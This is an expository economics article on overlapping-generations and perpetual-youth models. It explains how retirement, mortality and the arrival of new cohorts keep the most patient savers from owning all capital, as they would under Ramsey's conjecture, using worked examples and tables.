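# Finite lifetimes and overlapping generations as a limit on the wealth of patient savers

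## Why the most patient saver would own everything if nobody died

A patient saver is someone who gives almost as much weight to wellbeing in later years as to wellbeing now. Patient people save more than impatient ones, and they also save much of the interest they earn. In the simplest models of saving, this continues until the most patient saver owns all the capital in the economy. Real economies do not look like that, partly because people spend their savings in old age and eventually die, while newcomers keep entering without a fortune. Economists study these forces in overlapping-generations models, in which new cohorts (groups of people who enter the economy at the same time) keep arriving while older ones are still alive. To judge how much these forces matter, we first need to know what would happen without them.

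The discount rate, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the yearly rate at which a saver values future wellbeing less than present wellbeing. At a discount rate of 1%, wellbeing a century away counts for 37% of the same wellbeing today; at 4% it counts for about 2%. The interest rate, r, is the yearly return on savings after inflation. The discount rate applies to wellbeing, not money, a distinction the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey drew in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Anyone who can borrow and lend at 5%, patient or impatient, has to regard £1 now and £1.05 next year as equally good, because they can exchange one for the other.

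### How fast an undying saver's wealth grows

An undying saver is an owner with no fixed lifespan and no retirement. If this saver delays spending a pound, the pound grows at the rate r, while the saver discounts the enjoyment it will buy at the rate ρ. Under an optimal plan, the saver cannot gain by spending a pound earlier or later. Marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more pound of spending, must therefore fall at exactly r − ρ a year, which is Ramsey's rule.

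Getting from there to wealth takes an assumption about how quickly extra spending loses its appeal. The convenient one is logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing. Marginal utility is then 1/c, where c is yearly spending, and if 1/c falls at r − ρ, spending must rise at r − ρ. A logarithmic saver also spends the same fraction of wealth every year, and that fraction is ρ. (A plan that starts at ρ times wealth and grows at r − ρ has a present value exactly equal to the wealth, so it uses up the saver's means with nothing left over.) Wealth W earns rW and loses ρW to spending, which leaves

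growth of wealth = r − ρ.

W includes human wealth, the present value of the saver's future wages. For an owner who lives on capital alone, W is just the savings.

Suppose two such owners start with equal wealth and no wages, one with a discount rate of 1% and the other with 4%. If the interest rate is 5%, the patient saver's wealth grows at 4% a year and the impatient saver's at 1%. After a century, the patient saver's wealth has multiplied by about 55 and the impatient saver's by 2.7, so the patient saver is about 20 times as rich as the impatient one. If the interest rate is 2%, the patient saver's wealth multiplies by 2.7 over the century and the impatient saver's falls by 86%, and the ratio is again about 20. Both savers earn the same interest rate, so it cancels out of the ratio. The ratio therefore grows at 3% a year, the difference between the two discount rates, even if the interest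 rate changes.

| Years | Patient saver's wealth relative to the impatient saver's | Patient saver's wealth share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 100 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 400 | 99.8% |
| 300 | 8,100 | 99.99% |

A wealth share is the fraction of all wealth that an owner holds. The gap between more and less patient savers is noticeable over a forty-year career, but it takes centuries to become enormous.

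These figures also depend on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If marginal utility is instead inversely proportional to the square of spending, so that people tire of extra consumption faster, Ramsey's rule makes spending grow at half of r − ρ. The ratio is then about 4.5 after 100 years and 90 after 300. The patient saver still ends up with almost everything, but it takes much longer.

In the logarithmic case, the fraction of wealth each owner spends determines who ends up owning everything, and the discount rate is only one influence on that fraction. *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2018) considers savers who also have a present bias, which means they mark down everything after the present by a fixed proportion on top of the yearly discounting. By the paper's formula, a saver with a 1% discount rate who marks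 the whole future down by three quarters spends exactly the same fraction of wealth as an unbiased saver with a 4% discount rate, and would do no better.

### Types and lineages

"The most patient saver" is unambiguous when there is only one saver of each kind. Real populations include many people of similar patience, so we need to distinguish claims about a type from claims about a lineage. A type is all savers who share one discount rate, whenever they were born. A lineage is one owner and the heirs or successors who take over that owner's fortune.

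Suppose 1,000 savers who never die start with equal wealth, and 10 of them have a discount rate of 1% while the other 990 have a rate of 4%. The patient type starts with 1% of the wealth and has 17% after one century and 99% after three. Wealth grows at the same pace for savers with the same discount rate, so they keep the relative positions they started with. Each of the 10 patient savers therefore has just under 10% of all wealth after three centuries and can never have more than 10%. If the population were ten million in the same proportions, the patient type's share would be the same, but each patient saver would end up with only about a thousandth of one percent. So proving that the most patient type ends up with everything doesn't prove that any one saver does.

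### What accumulation does to the interest rate

So far the interest rate, r, has been taken as given, but in an economy it depends on how much capital there is. People put the first machines to the best uses, so each further machine adds less, and r falls as savers accumulate capital. Hayashi (2020), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, compares this case with one where r is fixed. At a fixed r, savers with a discount rate below r grow rich without limit, while the wealth of those with a rate above it shrinks towards zero. When r falls with accumulation, only those with the lowest discount rate still own capital in the long run.

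If the interest rate, r, starts at 5%, both savers accumulate wealth and r drifts down. At 4% the impatient saver stops adding to wealth, but the patient saver, whose discount rate is 1%, keeps adding to it. Below 4% the impatient saver runs wealth down. The interest rate stops falling only as it approaches 1%, where the patient saver also has no reason to add more. By then the impatient saver's remaining wealth is shrinking by 3% a year. Suen (2012) explains in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income* that a saver will hold a constant positive amount of wealth only if the interest rate equals that saver's own discount rate, and savers with different discount rates cannot all meet this condition because they face the same interest rate.

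Growth raises the long-run interest rate, r, but the most patient saver still ends up owning everything. If output and wages grow at 2% a year, the patient saver's wealth has to grow at 2% to keep up, so r settles at 1% + 2% = 3%. The impatient saver's wealth then shrinks by 1% a year while the economy grows by 2%.

The result does not require r to fall. Drugeon and Wigniolle also treat an economy whose returns stay constant however much capital it has. Everyone's wealth can grow for ever, but at different rates, so everyone's wealth except the fastest grower's becomes negligible by comparison. However, Augeraud-Veron, Boucekkine and colleagues (2024), in *Fifty years of mathematical growth theory*, report Jensen's finding that with unbounded growth, different starting distributions generally lead to different long-run ones. Jensen's consumers differ in the curvature of their utility as well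 as in patience, though. For logarithmic savers who earn the same return, the ratio in the table implies that the starting distribution does not affect the long-run one.

This result assumes that everyone earns the same return. If an impatient owner earned three percentage points more than the patient one, their wealth would grow equally fast forever. *Time preference and productivity* (2026) models people who differ in both patience and how productively they use capital. Only one of them ends up producing, and when lenders demand enough collateral, that person may not be the most productive.

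### Ramsey's conjecture and its proofs

Economists call the long-run state in which only the most patient type owns capital the Ramsey outcome, after the last two pages of Ramsey's 1928 article. Most of the article is about how much a nation ought to save, and Ramsey considered discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". At the end, however, Ramsey imagined families that live for ever and discount at different constant rates. No family can survive below a subsistence income, and some finite income gives a family all the wellbeing it could conceivably have, which Ramsey called bliss. Families with a discount rate below the interest rate r raise their spending until they reach bliss, and families with a discount rate above r cut theirs until they reach subsistence. The economy can reach equilibrium only when it is divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident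 at the subsistence level".

Ramsey's thrifty class can contain several types because each stops saving once it reaches bliss, the ceiling on wellbeing. If there is no ceiling, and more spending always adds some wellbeing, the most patient type can keep accumulating until r is too low for everyone else to keep saving. This modern form of the conjecture was proved only half a century later.

In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) models households that live for ever, each with its own constant discount rate. They take prices as given and may not borrow against future wages. In the steady state (a state that repeats itself once reached), the interest rate equals the lowest discount rate, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages. This is less bleak than Ramsey's version. If one third of national income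 goes to owners of capital, the other two thirds still goes to labour, most of it to people who own no capital.

In the year-by-year version of the model, an economy might never reach that state. According to *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* (Becker, Borissov and Dubey, 2015), Becker and Foias found in 1987 that the capital stock might fluctuate for ever. They also showed that this cannot happen if total income from capital always rises with the amount of capital. In 2013 Mitra and Sorger proved that no such condition is needed in continuous time, the setting Ramsey used.

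In *An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory*, Bewley (1982) proved the harsher result that, in the long run, the most patient consumer has all the capital and everyone else's consumption goes to zero. Bewley's consumers are immortal and finite in number, and they trade in complete markets, where anyone can trade today for delivery at any future date. An impatient consumer can therefore sell an endless stream of future wages in advance and spend the proceeds early.

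Becker, Borissov and Dubey connect the two proofs by letting households borrow against a limited number of years of future wages. Impatient households borrow up to the limit and stay there. They spend all their wages servicing the debt and live on new loans. At an interest rate of 1%, the steady-state formulas give the following.

| Years of future wages a household may borrow against | Debt, in years of wages | Spending, as a share of wages |
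|---|---|---|
| 0 (Becker) | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 91% |
| 30 | 26 | 74% |
| 100 | 63 | 37% |
| No limit (Bewley) | 100 | 0% |

The amount of capital, total output and the interest rate are the same in every row. Looser credit only moves consumption from the impatient to the patient. The patient own all the capital and are also owed everyone else's debts, so they hold more than 100% of net wealth. The impatient chose to spend early, so they have not been tricked. Hayashi objects that if a household that never dies stands for a family, the descendants who live with the debts did not make that choice.

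Suen lists several changes besides death that prevent the Ramsey outcome, including progressive taxes and savers so large that their own decisions move the interest rate. Suen adds a preference for wealth for its own sake, which keeps impatient people holding some capital even when r is below their discount rate. Other changes don't prevent the outcome. Hayashi lets households pay to become more patient, through education for example, and they still divide into those who grow rich and those who grow poor. Since mortality is only one of several possible explanations, the fact that impatient people own houses and shares is weak evidence for it.

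### Three omissions

Just before the two-class ending, Ramsey described a different community, whose members do not care about their heirs. They start work with no capital, save for old age, and have spent everything by the time they die, while others like them are born at evenly spaced dates. Each type then holds a constant amount of capital (or of debt, if it is impatient enough), and no type ends up owning everything. Ramsey changed three assumptions at once to get this result, and later discussions often treat all three as mortality.

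Ageing ends people's earning power before it ends their lives, so they have a reason for life-cycle saving, in which they save from wages while working and spend the money in retirement. Death ends a saver's plan. The perpetual-youth model isolates the effect of death by giving everyone the same death rate at every age, so that people die without ageing. Arrival is the entry of people who own nothing and for whom no existing owner has provided. Human generations combine all three, but arrival can occur without the other two. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy in which newcomers keep entering with no wealth and nobody ever dies.

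## Ageing: saving for retirement and spending it

People who save only for their own retirement have no reason to die with the money unspent. Between 1952 and 1954, the economists Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg built a theory of national wealth on this kind of saving, called life-cycle saving.

In the simplest case, the interest rate is zero, the wage is the same every year and nobody leaves a bequest. Suppose people work for 40 years, live for another 10, and want to spend the same amount each year. They save a fifth of their wages, retire with eight years' pay and use it up by the time they die. Everyone starts and ends adult life with no wealth, but at any moment most people are somewhere in between, so the economy always holds a lot of wealth. Modigliani (1985), in *Life Cycle, Individual Thrift and the Wealth of Nations*, calculates that national wealth, measured in years of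 national income, equals half the length of retirement. With ten-year retirements, that is five years of income, close to early estimates for the United States.

Before the life-cycle theory, economists traced most wealth to inheritance. In the life-cycle account, retired people sell their assets to younger people who are still saving, as Deaton (2005) explains in *Franco Modigliani and the life-cycle theory of consumption*. Houses and shares can therefore last for centuries even if no family's fortune does.

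### Patience in a life of two periods

The effect of patience is easiest to see in a model where people live for two 30-year periods, youth and old age, and work only in youth. At any date, one cohort is young and another is old.

The simplest version of Paul Samuelson's 1958 model has no durable goods. The Economist (2017) illustrates it with cacao pods that rot before the people who gathered them grow old. The young can provide for old age only by giving some pods to the old and relying on the next cohort to do the same for them. If the population grows by 1% a year and cohorts are 30 years apart, each cohort is about 35% larger than the last, so each old person can receive 1.35 pods for every pod they gave when young. Population growth thus takes the place of interest. Nobody in this economy can build up a fortune, however patient they are, because they can't own anything that lasts.

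*National Debt in a Neoclassical Growth Model* (Diamond, 1965) added durable capital to the overlapping-generations model. The young earn a wage, spend part of it and lend the rest to entrepreneurs, who use it as capital in the next period. When the lenders are old, they get their savings back with interest, spend everything and die.

How much do the young save? Under logarithmic utility, a pound spent in youth adds 1/c₁ of wellbeing, where c₁ is spending in youth. If the saver keeps the pound, it becomes 1 + r pounds in old age, with r here standing for the interest earned over the whole 30 years. Each of those pounds adds β/c₂, where c₂ is spending in old age and β is the weight that the saver puts on old age. The best plan makes the two gains equal, so c₂ = β(1 + r)c₁. But the old live on their savings and interest, so c₂ is also (1 + r) times savings. Savings must therefore equal βc₁,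 and since spending and saving in youth add up to the wage,

savings = β/(1 + β) × wage.

The interest rate does not appear in this saving rule. A higher rate increases the return on each pound saved, but it also means that people need to save fewer pounds to reach a given standard of living in old age, and under logarithmic utility the two effects cancel. Johns Hopkins University's *The Diamond OLG Model* uses the same rule and notes that it implies the old own the entire capital stock and consume all of it.

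A discount rate of 1% gives a β of about 0.74 over 30 years, and a rate of 4% gives about 0.30. The patient saver therefore saves 43% of the wage and the impatient saver 23%, so the patient saver retires with about 1.8 times as much. Each later generation also starts with only a wage, so the ratio stays at about 1.8. If savers with these two discount rates lived forever, the ratio would pass 8,000 after three centuries.

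Greater patience would not add much to saving. Someone who gives old age as much weight as youth saves half the wage, only 2.2 times as much as the 4% saver.

The interest rate also settles at a different level. Suppose that the population is constant, capital does not wear out and a third of national income goes to owners of capital. The capital stock then equals what the previous cohort saved from its wages, which are the other two thirds of income. The return over 30 years is capital's income divided by the capital stock, which works out to one half divided by the average fraction of wages saved. The table shows this return as a yearly rate.

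| Patient savers (1%) as a share of each cohort | Their share of capital | Yearly interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 17% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 65% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 2.6% |

If savers lived forever, a patient minority of any size would eventually own all the capital and push the interest rate down to 1%. With finite lifetimes, a patient minority of 1% permanently holds 1.8% of the capital and hardly affects the interest rate.

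A more realistic timetable gives results similar to those of the two-period model. With a 40-year career, a 20-year retirement and no limit on borrowing, a logarithmic saver with a 1% discount rate sets aside 27% of the present value of lifetime wages for retirement, and one with a 4% rate sets aside 12%. These fractions are again the same at any interest rate. The more patient saver has 2.2 times as much wealth as the other at retirement and about 3 times as much near the end of life, when both have almost nothing left. The ratio is smaller if marginal utility falls faster with spending than logarithmic utility implies. In the two-period model, it is about 1.4 if marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of spending and the interest rate is 3.9% a year.

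### A patient country next to an impatient one

Buiter (1979), in *Time Preference and International Lending and Borrowing in an Overlapping Generations Model*, linked two Diamond-style economies that differ only in patience. Capital moves freely between them but workers do not, and both countries end up with the same interest rate and wage. The more patient country saves more than its own firms want to use at that interest rate and lends the rest abroad.

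If the countries are equally large and their discount rates are 1% and 4%, the saving fractions above imply that the patient country owns 65% of the world's capital, which is all of its own and about 30% of its neighbour's. This share doesn't grow from one generation to the next.

Even so, if its population is growing, the patient country runs a current account surplus forever and keeps adding to its claims on foreigners. Buiter shows that the long-run surplus equals the population growth rate multiplied by the country's existing claims, which is just enough to keep claims per person constant. If the population is not growing, the long-run surplus is zero and total claims stay constant.

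Before the long run, the patient country can even run a deficit. Its retirees have more savings to spend than retirees in the impatient country, and if total wages are falling, its young people save too little to offset this spending. The impatient country also benefits, because foreign capital eventually raises its wages, but its first young cohort after the countries open their markets loses. That cohort's wages have not risen yet, and the inflow of capital reduces the interest on its savings.

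### When the young must buy the capital stock

In the economies described so far, each addition to capital earns less than the last, which would eventually stop accumulation even if people lived for ever. In *Finite Lifetimes and Growth*, Jones and Manuelli (1990) asked whether finite lives would also stop it in economies where returns can stay high enough for savers who never die to keep accumulating for ever. They found that, with finite lives, long-run growth is zero in every economy that has no increasing returns to scale and only one good, which people can either consume or use as capital.

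Fuster (1998), in *Effects of uncertain lifetime and annuity insurance on capital accumulation and growth*, explains that for the economy to keep growing, each young generation has to buy a larger capital stock from the old than the last generation did, using only its wages. But wages grow more slowly than capital. Suppose capital produces some output on its own and some together with workers, who are paid only out of the second part. If that part rises with the cube root of capital, eight times as much capital only doubles wages, so the young would have to save four times as large a fraction of their wages to buy it. At some point even saving the entire wage is not enough. A high return on capital doesn't solve the problem, because it goes to the old, who are about to spend it.

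In the two-period model, this limits the combined wealth of all savers, patient and impatient, to at most one generation's wages. Savers who live forever face no such limit because they can reinvest the income from capital.

Jones and Manuelli found several ways that long-run growth is possible despite this obstacle. A government can tax capital income and give the proceeds to the young. Small taxes of this kind raise the growth rate, but high enough ones reduce it. Growth can also continue if capital goods keep getting cheaper relative to everything else, since the young can then afford more of them. Fuster adds unplanned bequests, which give some young people more than a wage to save from.

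### Inferring patience from wealth at different ages

The two-period model gives the effect of a given difference in patience, but not how much people actually differ. We can't infer patience from wealth alone, because a rich person may simply have earned more. Hendricks (2005), in *How Important Is Discount Rate Heterogeneity for Wealth Inequality?*, instead used how wealth inequality changes with age. Young people save mainly as a cushion against bad years, and their savings depend largely on their early earnings. By the time they approach retirement, their wealth also depends on decades of choices about how much to save. Differences in patience should therefore add most to inequality among older people.

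Hendricks used data on household wealth in 1984, 1989, 1994 and 1999 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that follows the same families over time. Hendricks measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households have equal wealth and close to 1 when one household has everything. A cohort's Gini fell from 0.87 at age 25 to 0.65 at age 60, then levelled off.

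The next step was to simulate an economy of people who enter at 22, retire at 64, live to 90 at most and face realistic ups and downs in earnings. When all of them were equally patient and left no deliberate bequests, the simulation produced too much inequality among the young and too little from middle age onwards. Hendricks then had a computer search for the mix of seven discount rates, from about 11% down to minus 2%, that best reproduced the pattern in the survey. (At a negative discount rate, people give later wellbeing more weight than present wellbeing.)

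In Hendricks's estimates, differences in patience add between 0.06 and 0.11 to the Gini coefficient for the whole population, and between 3 and 13 percentage points to the share of wealth held by the richest 1%. The effect on the richest depends on what is assumed about bequests. If the state confiscates whatever people leave at death, differences in patience raise the top 1%'s share from 10% to 14%. If parents care about their children's wellbeing as much as their own, and half of children inherit their parents' patience, they raise it from 9% to 23%. The share in the survey is 24%.

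The method does best at reproducing the inequality of wealth at retirement among American households with similar lifetime earnings, which equal patience cannot explain. The Gini of that wealth is 0.58. In the version without bequests, the simulation gives 0.27 when everyone is equally patient and 0.55 with the estimated differences in patience. The 1% and 4% savers of the two-period model differ too little to produce this much inequality. If each type made up half the population and everyone earned the same wage, the Gini at retirement would be only 0.15.

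The estimated discount rates deserve less confidence. In the simulation without bequests, a quarter of households have a rate of about 11%, and three in ten have a rate of about 1% or less. In the simulation with altruistic parents, four in five households have the same rate, about 7%. So we can't use the method to measure how patient people are until we know why they leave bequests. Some of the inequality it attributes to patience could also have other causes that the simulation leaves out, such as running a business or having access to better investments. The estimates are also poor evidence about the largest fortunes, because the survey contains too few very rich households. Hendricks therefore regards the simulated economy as a picture of the lower 99%.

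In 1998 the economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith simulated an economy of households that live forever. When they gave the households yearly discount factors that differed by at most 0.6%, the wealth Gini rose from 0.25 to 0.82. Hendricks put the same differences into the life-cycle economy, and the Gini rose by less than 0.01.

One reason is that impatient people also have to save for retirement and for bad years, which limits how low their wealth falls. Another is that this saving pushes the interest rate down relative to people's discount rates, so slightly greater patience is no longer enough to make anyone accumulate without limit. To check the explanation, Hendricks removed retirement and most of the earnings risk from the version with altruistic parents. The same small differences in patience then raised the Gini from 0.38 to 0.61. The experiment removed two motives for saving at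 once, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to retirement alone.

### Whether retired people spend their savings

In the two-period model, people use up their savings before they die. Modigliani's 1985 review of the evidence found that people spent their savings more slowly than the theory implies. Most studies showed a cohort's wealth peaking between the ages of 60 and 65 and then declining, but some found little decline, and one found wealth still rising relative to income. A large study by Michael Hurd, which followed the same retired people over time, found that their wealth fell, especially when their homes were excluded.

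Some of the apparent reluctance to spend comes from how researchers measure it. Richer people tend to live longer, so the 85-year-olds in a survey come from a wealthier group than the 70-year-olds. Poor old people are also more likely to move in with younger relatives, which removes them from the count of elderly households. Both effects make people appear to hold on to their wealth as they age, even if each of them is spending it.

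Pensions create another bias. Part of a typical pension payment returns the retired person's own earlier contributions, but surveys usually record all of it as income. Deaton gives the example of workers who leave their employers' contributions out of their reported income, so surveys understate both how much people save when young and how much of those savings they spend when old. The decline in wealth after retirement is clearer when researchers include pension funds, and pronounced when they also count the value of future social security payments. Deaton accepts including pension funds but is more doubtful about counting social security, because saving forced by a government scheme is weak evidence that people would have saved voluntarily.

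These corrections narrow the gap but do not close it. Deaton reported in 2005 that many investigators still found that old people keep more of their assets than the theory predicts, and that many old people apparently save part of their income. Where researchers could detect retirement saving, it often began only in middle age and was too small to prevent a sharp fall in consumption at retirement.

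The consequences for patient savers depend on where their unspent money goes when they die. In Hendricks's version with confiscation, the next cohort starts with nothing, so no fortune can grow from one generation to the next. If the money goes to heirs instead, a patient family can add to it for several generations.

People may spend less of their savings in retirement because they want to leave bequests. Modigliani thought that most households set aside almost nothing for bequests, and that the share of resources they set aside rises steeply only among those with the greatest lifetime resources. If so, life-cycle saving explains ordinary retirement savings much better than large fortunes, which their owners could not easily spend in one retirement anyway.

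Medical costs are another reason for retirees to spend cautiously. A retiree may need years of nursing care, which can be very expensive, or may die suddenly and need none. Someone who keeps enough money to cover years of care will often die with most of it unspent, even without wanting to leave a bequest.

The same applies to the length of life. A 75-year-old retiree who plans to use up their savings by 85 could face ten years of poverty if they live to 95. Modigliani cites calculations by James Davies in which this uncertainty reduces spending more and more as people get older, and could explain most of the slowness with which their wealth declines. Retired people could avoid the problem by buying an annuity, a contract under which the seller pays extra interest for as long as the saver lives and keeps the savings when the saver dies. They could then spend more each year without running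 out, and would leave nothing behind. But in 1985 Modigliani described annuities outside group pension schemes as extremely rare. Sellers offer poor terms partly because the people most eager to buy are those who expect to live a long time.

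## Death: the perpetual-youth model with patient and impatient savers

Ageing gives people a reason to spend their savings, and when they die, on a date they can't know in advance, they lose whatever is left. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), Yaari worked out how people should save under this uncertainty. According to Milevsky's *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, he was the first economist to bring annuities into the theory of life-cycle saving. In 1985 Olivier Blanchard built the perpetual-youth model by putting Yaari's savers into an economy where the death rate is the same at every age.

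### How death changes a saver's plan

The death rate, p, is the yearly chance of dying. If it is 2%, everyone can expect to live another 1/p = 50 years. Johns Hopkins University's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth* notes that this is as true of someone who has already lived for a thousand years as of someone born yesterday. Of each cohort, 37% survive for 50 years, 14% for 100 and 0.25% for 300. Every year as many newcomers enter as people die, and the newcomers' only wealth is their future wages.

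People who might die have less reason to plan for the future because they may not live to enjoy it. A saver with a 1% discount rate and a 2% death rate plans like a saver who never dies and has a 3% discount rate. On its own, this would make everyone save less.

Savers who do not care what happens to their money after they die can sell the right to it by buying an annuity. Suppose 1,000 people each put £100,000 into annuities. If 20 of them die within the year, the annuity company keeps £2 million, enough to pay each customer £2,000, or 2% of their savings. A company that breaks even can therefore pay the death rate, p, on top of the interest rate, r, so savers earn r + p. Yaari showed that people who do not want to leave a bequest should put all their savings into annuities on these terms. Borrowers also pay r + p, and in return the lender writes off the debt if they die.

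The saver now discounts at ρ + p and earns r + p. Under logarithmic utility, yearly spending is ρ + p times total wealth, which is savings plus human wealth, h (the present value of future wages). Total wealth then grows at

(r + p) − (ρ + p) = r − ρ.

The death rate cancels out, so a patient saver with annuities gets richer exactly as fast as one who never dies. The holding ends when the saver dies, and in this model nobody inherits it.

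If the interest rate r and the death rate p are both 2%, human wealth is worth 25 years' wages. A newcomer with a 1% discount rate spends 3% of that in the first year, or three quarters of the wage, and saves the rest. A newcomer with a 4% discount rate spends 6%, or one and a half times the wage, and borrows the difference.

Without annuities, savers earn r but still discount at ρ + p, so the wealth of someone who lives on capital grows at r − ρ − p. With an interest rate of 4% and a death rate of 2%, the wealth of a saver with ρ = 1% grows by a factor of 4.5 in 50 years with annuities, but only 1.6 without them. *The Dynamics of Pareto Distributed Wealth in a Small Open Economy* (Birkner, Scheuer and Wälde, 2021) studies an economy without annuities, in which the state collects all wealth at death and gives every newcomer the same starting sum.

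Most real savers are closer to the case without annuities. Davidoff, Brown and Diamond, in *Annuities and Individual Welfare*, found that putting at least some savings into annuities is still the best choice under much weaker assumptions than Yaari's. They think psychological biases plausibly explain why people buy so few. The calculations that follow assume annuities unless stated otherwise. This assumption helps patient people accumulate wealth, because annuities pass the savings of the dead to other savers.

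### The average wealth of each type

Three things change the total wealth of a type. The wealth of its living members grows at r − ρ, deaths remove a fraction p of it each year, and newcomers, who make up a fraction p of the type, bring h each. Average total wealth stops changing when the newcomers' contribution equals the net loss from the other two, so that

average total wealth × (p + ρ − r) = p × h,

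which gives

average total wealth = h × p/(p + ρ − r).

At an interest rate of 2% and a death rate of 2%, savers with a 1% discount rate have average wealth of 2h, and those with a 4% discount rate have average wealth of 0.5h. The patient savers are four times as rich on average, and this ratio stays constant over time.

Total wealth includes wages that people have not earned yet, so the difference in savings is starker. After subtracting h from both averages, the patient have average savings of h, or 25 years' wages, and the impatient have average debts of half that.

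The formula holds only if r is below ρ + p, which means that people die faster than the survivors' wealth grows. Otherwise mortality does not limit the wealth of a patient type. Suppose r is 5%. The 1% savers in any cohort die at 2% a year, but each survivor's wealth grows at 4%, so the cohort's total wealth rises even as its numbers fall. The average wealth of the type rises without limit, although every member eventually dies and nobody inherits anything.

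The closer a type is to this threshold, the more a small change in the death rate matters. The table keeps r at 2%.

| Death rate | Expected remaining life | Average total wealth, 1% savers | Average total wealth, 4% savers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 91 years | 11h | 0.35h | 31 |
| 1.5% | 67 years | 3h | 0.43h | 7 |
| 2% | 50 years | 2h | 0.5h | 4 |
| 3% | 33 years | 1.5h | 0.6h | 2.5 |
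| 5% | 20 years | 1.25h | 0.71h | 1.75 |

At a death rate of 1% or less, the ratio has no upper limit. The largest ratios take the longest to develop. A type's average approaches its long-run level at a rate of p + ρ − r a year. For the patient type, half of the adjustment takes about 70 years at a death rate of 2% and about 700 years at a death rate of 1.1%.

As in the earlier models, patience matters less if marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of spending. The ratio at a 2% death rate is then 2 instead of 4.

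Without annuities, the threshold is higher. For a type of owners who live on capital, wealth then grows more slowly by p because they spend more relative to what they earn, and by another p because they die. If the savings of the dead go to the state, the type's average wealth stays finite as long as r is below ρ + 2p. For savers with a 1% discount rate and a 2% death rate, the limit is 5% instead of 3%.

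### Inequality within the patient type

Savers of the same type differ in wealth only because they differ in age. With r and p at 2%, the total wealth of a 1% saver doubles every 69 years, and a quarter of savers live that long. A quarter of the type therefore has more than 2h, a sixteenth has more than 4h, and so on. In general, for a type with r above ρ,

share of the type with total wealth above x = (h/x)^(p/(r − ρ)).

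This is a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people above a given level of wealth falls by the same proportion each time the level doubles. The exponent, p/(r − ρ), is 2 in this example. A lower exponent means a fatter tail, with more people holding very large fortunes. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Pareto distribution and r > g*, explains such distributions as "exponential growth that occurs over an exponentially-distributed amount of time".

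The richest 1% of the patient type hold 10% of its total wealth when the exponent is 2 and 22% when it is 1.5. The exponent falls to 1 when r reaches ρ + p, and at that point the type's average wealth stops being finite. Savers with a discount rate above r have no such tail, because their total wealth starts at h and shrinks as they get older.

This result interests economists because large fortunes also roughly follow a Pareto distribution, and the simplest models of savers who live forever do not explain why. Stachurski and Toda (2018) prove that if people live forever, earn a riskless return and have constant discount rates, the upper tail of wealth only reproduces the tail of income. *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (2026) lists lasting differences in patience and transfers between generations among the main mechanisms that can make the tail of wealth fatter.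 Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu (2016) show in *The Distribution of Wealth in the Blanchard–Yaari Model* that random investment returns can also do this. A Pareto tail in the data is therefore weak evidence that differences in patience produced it.

Annuities make the tail of the wealth distribution fatter. At an interest rate of 4% and a death rate of 2%, they lower the tail exponent from 2 to 2/3 for savers who live on capital and discount the future at 1%. With an exponent that low, these savers' average wealth is not finite.

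### Letting the interest rate adjust

In a closed economy, everyone's savings minus everyone's debts must equal the capital stock, and this determines the interest rate r. Johns Hopkins University's derivation shows that deaths raise r. Annuities pay survivors r + p, where p is the death rate, but the extra p comes from the wealth of people who die, so savers as a group earn only r. They still spend a fraction ρ + p of their total wealth, so they accumulate less capital than savers who never die would, and the return on capital is higher because capital is scarcer.

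Suppose again that the population is constant, capital does not wear out and a third of national income goes to owners of capital. If everyone has a 1% discount rate, the interest rate settles at 1% when nobody dies and at 2% when the death rate is 2%.

If some people have a discount rate of 1% and the others 4%, the interest rate must settle between 1% and 1% + p, where p is the death rate. At 1% or less, nobody would want to hold positive savings, so there would be no capital. At 1% + p or more, the patient type would accumulate without limit, which would push the rate down. As the death rate approaches zero, the upper bound falls to 1%, the patient type's discount rate, and the Ramsey outcome returns. The average total wealth of the impatient then falls to zero, because they borrow against all their future wages, as in Bewley's economy. If they could not borrow, they would live on their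 wages, as in Becker's.

The table shows how quickly the economy approaches this outcome when people can borrow freely. Shares are shares of total wealth, including human wealth.

| Death rate | Interest rate, half of each cohort patient | Patient type's share | Interest rate, 1% of each cohort patient | Patient type's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4% | 74% | 5.9% | 18% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 86% | 3.0% | 64% |
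| 1% | 1.7% | 92% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 95% | 1.5% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1.07% | 99% | 1.10% | 98% |
| Approaching 0 | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

The patient type holds most of the wealth in all but one of these cases, even though no one passes wealth on to heirs.

At a death rate of 2%, the patient 1% of each cohort owns the entire capital stock and is also owed large debts, whereas it owned only 1.8% of the capital in the two-period model. Savers in the perpetual-youth model never retire, so they can reinvest their interest for as long as they live. Death without ageing therefore limits the wealth of patient savers much less than a normal working life followed by retirement does.

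However, the figures for the small minority are unrealistic. At a death rate of 2%, the interest rate is so close to the threshold that the exponent of the minority's Pareto tail is 1.01. Half of the minority's wealth belongs to people who have been saving for more than 4,000 years, and no real population is large enough to include anyone who survives that long.

Blanchard also considered a version in which each person's wage declines steadily with age, as a rough substitute for retirement. Everyone then has a reason to save for later life, and the extra saving lowers the interest rate. If wages decline by 2% a year and the death rate is 2%, the interest rate in the economy with equal numbers of each type falls from 2.4% to 2.0%, and the patient type's share of total wealth falls from 86% to 80%. In the economy where the patient type is only 1% of the population, its share falls from 64%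 to 40%.

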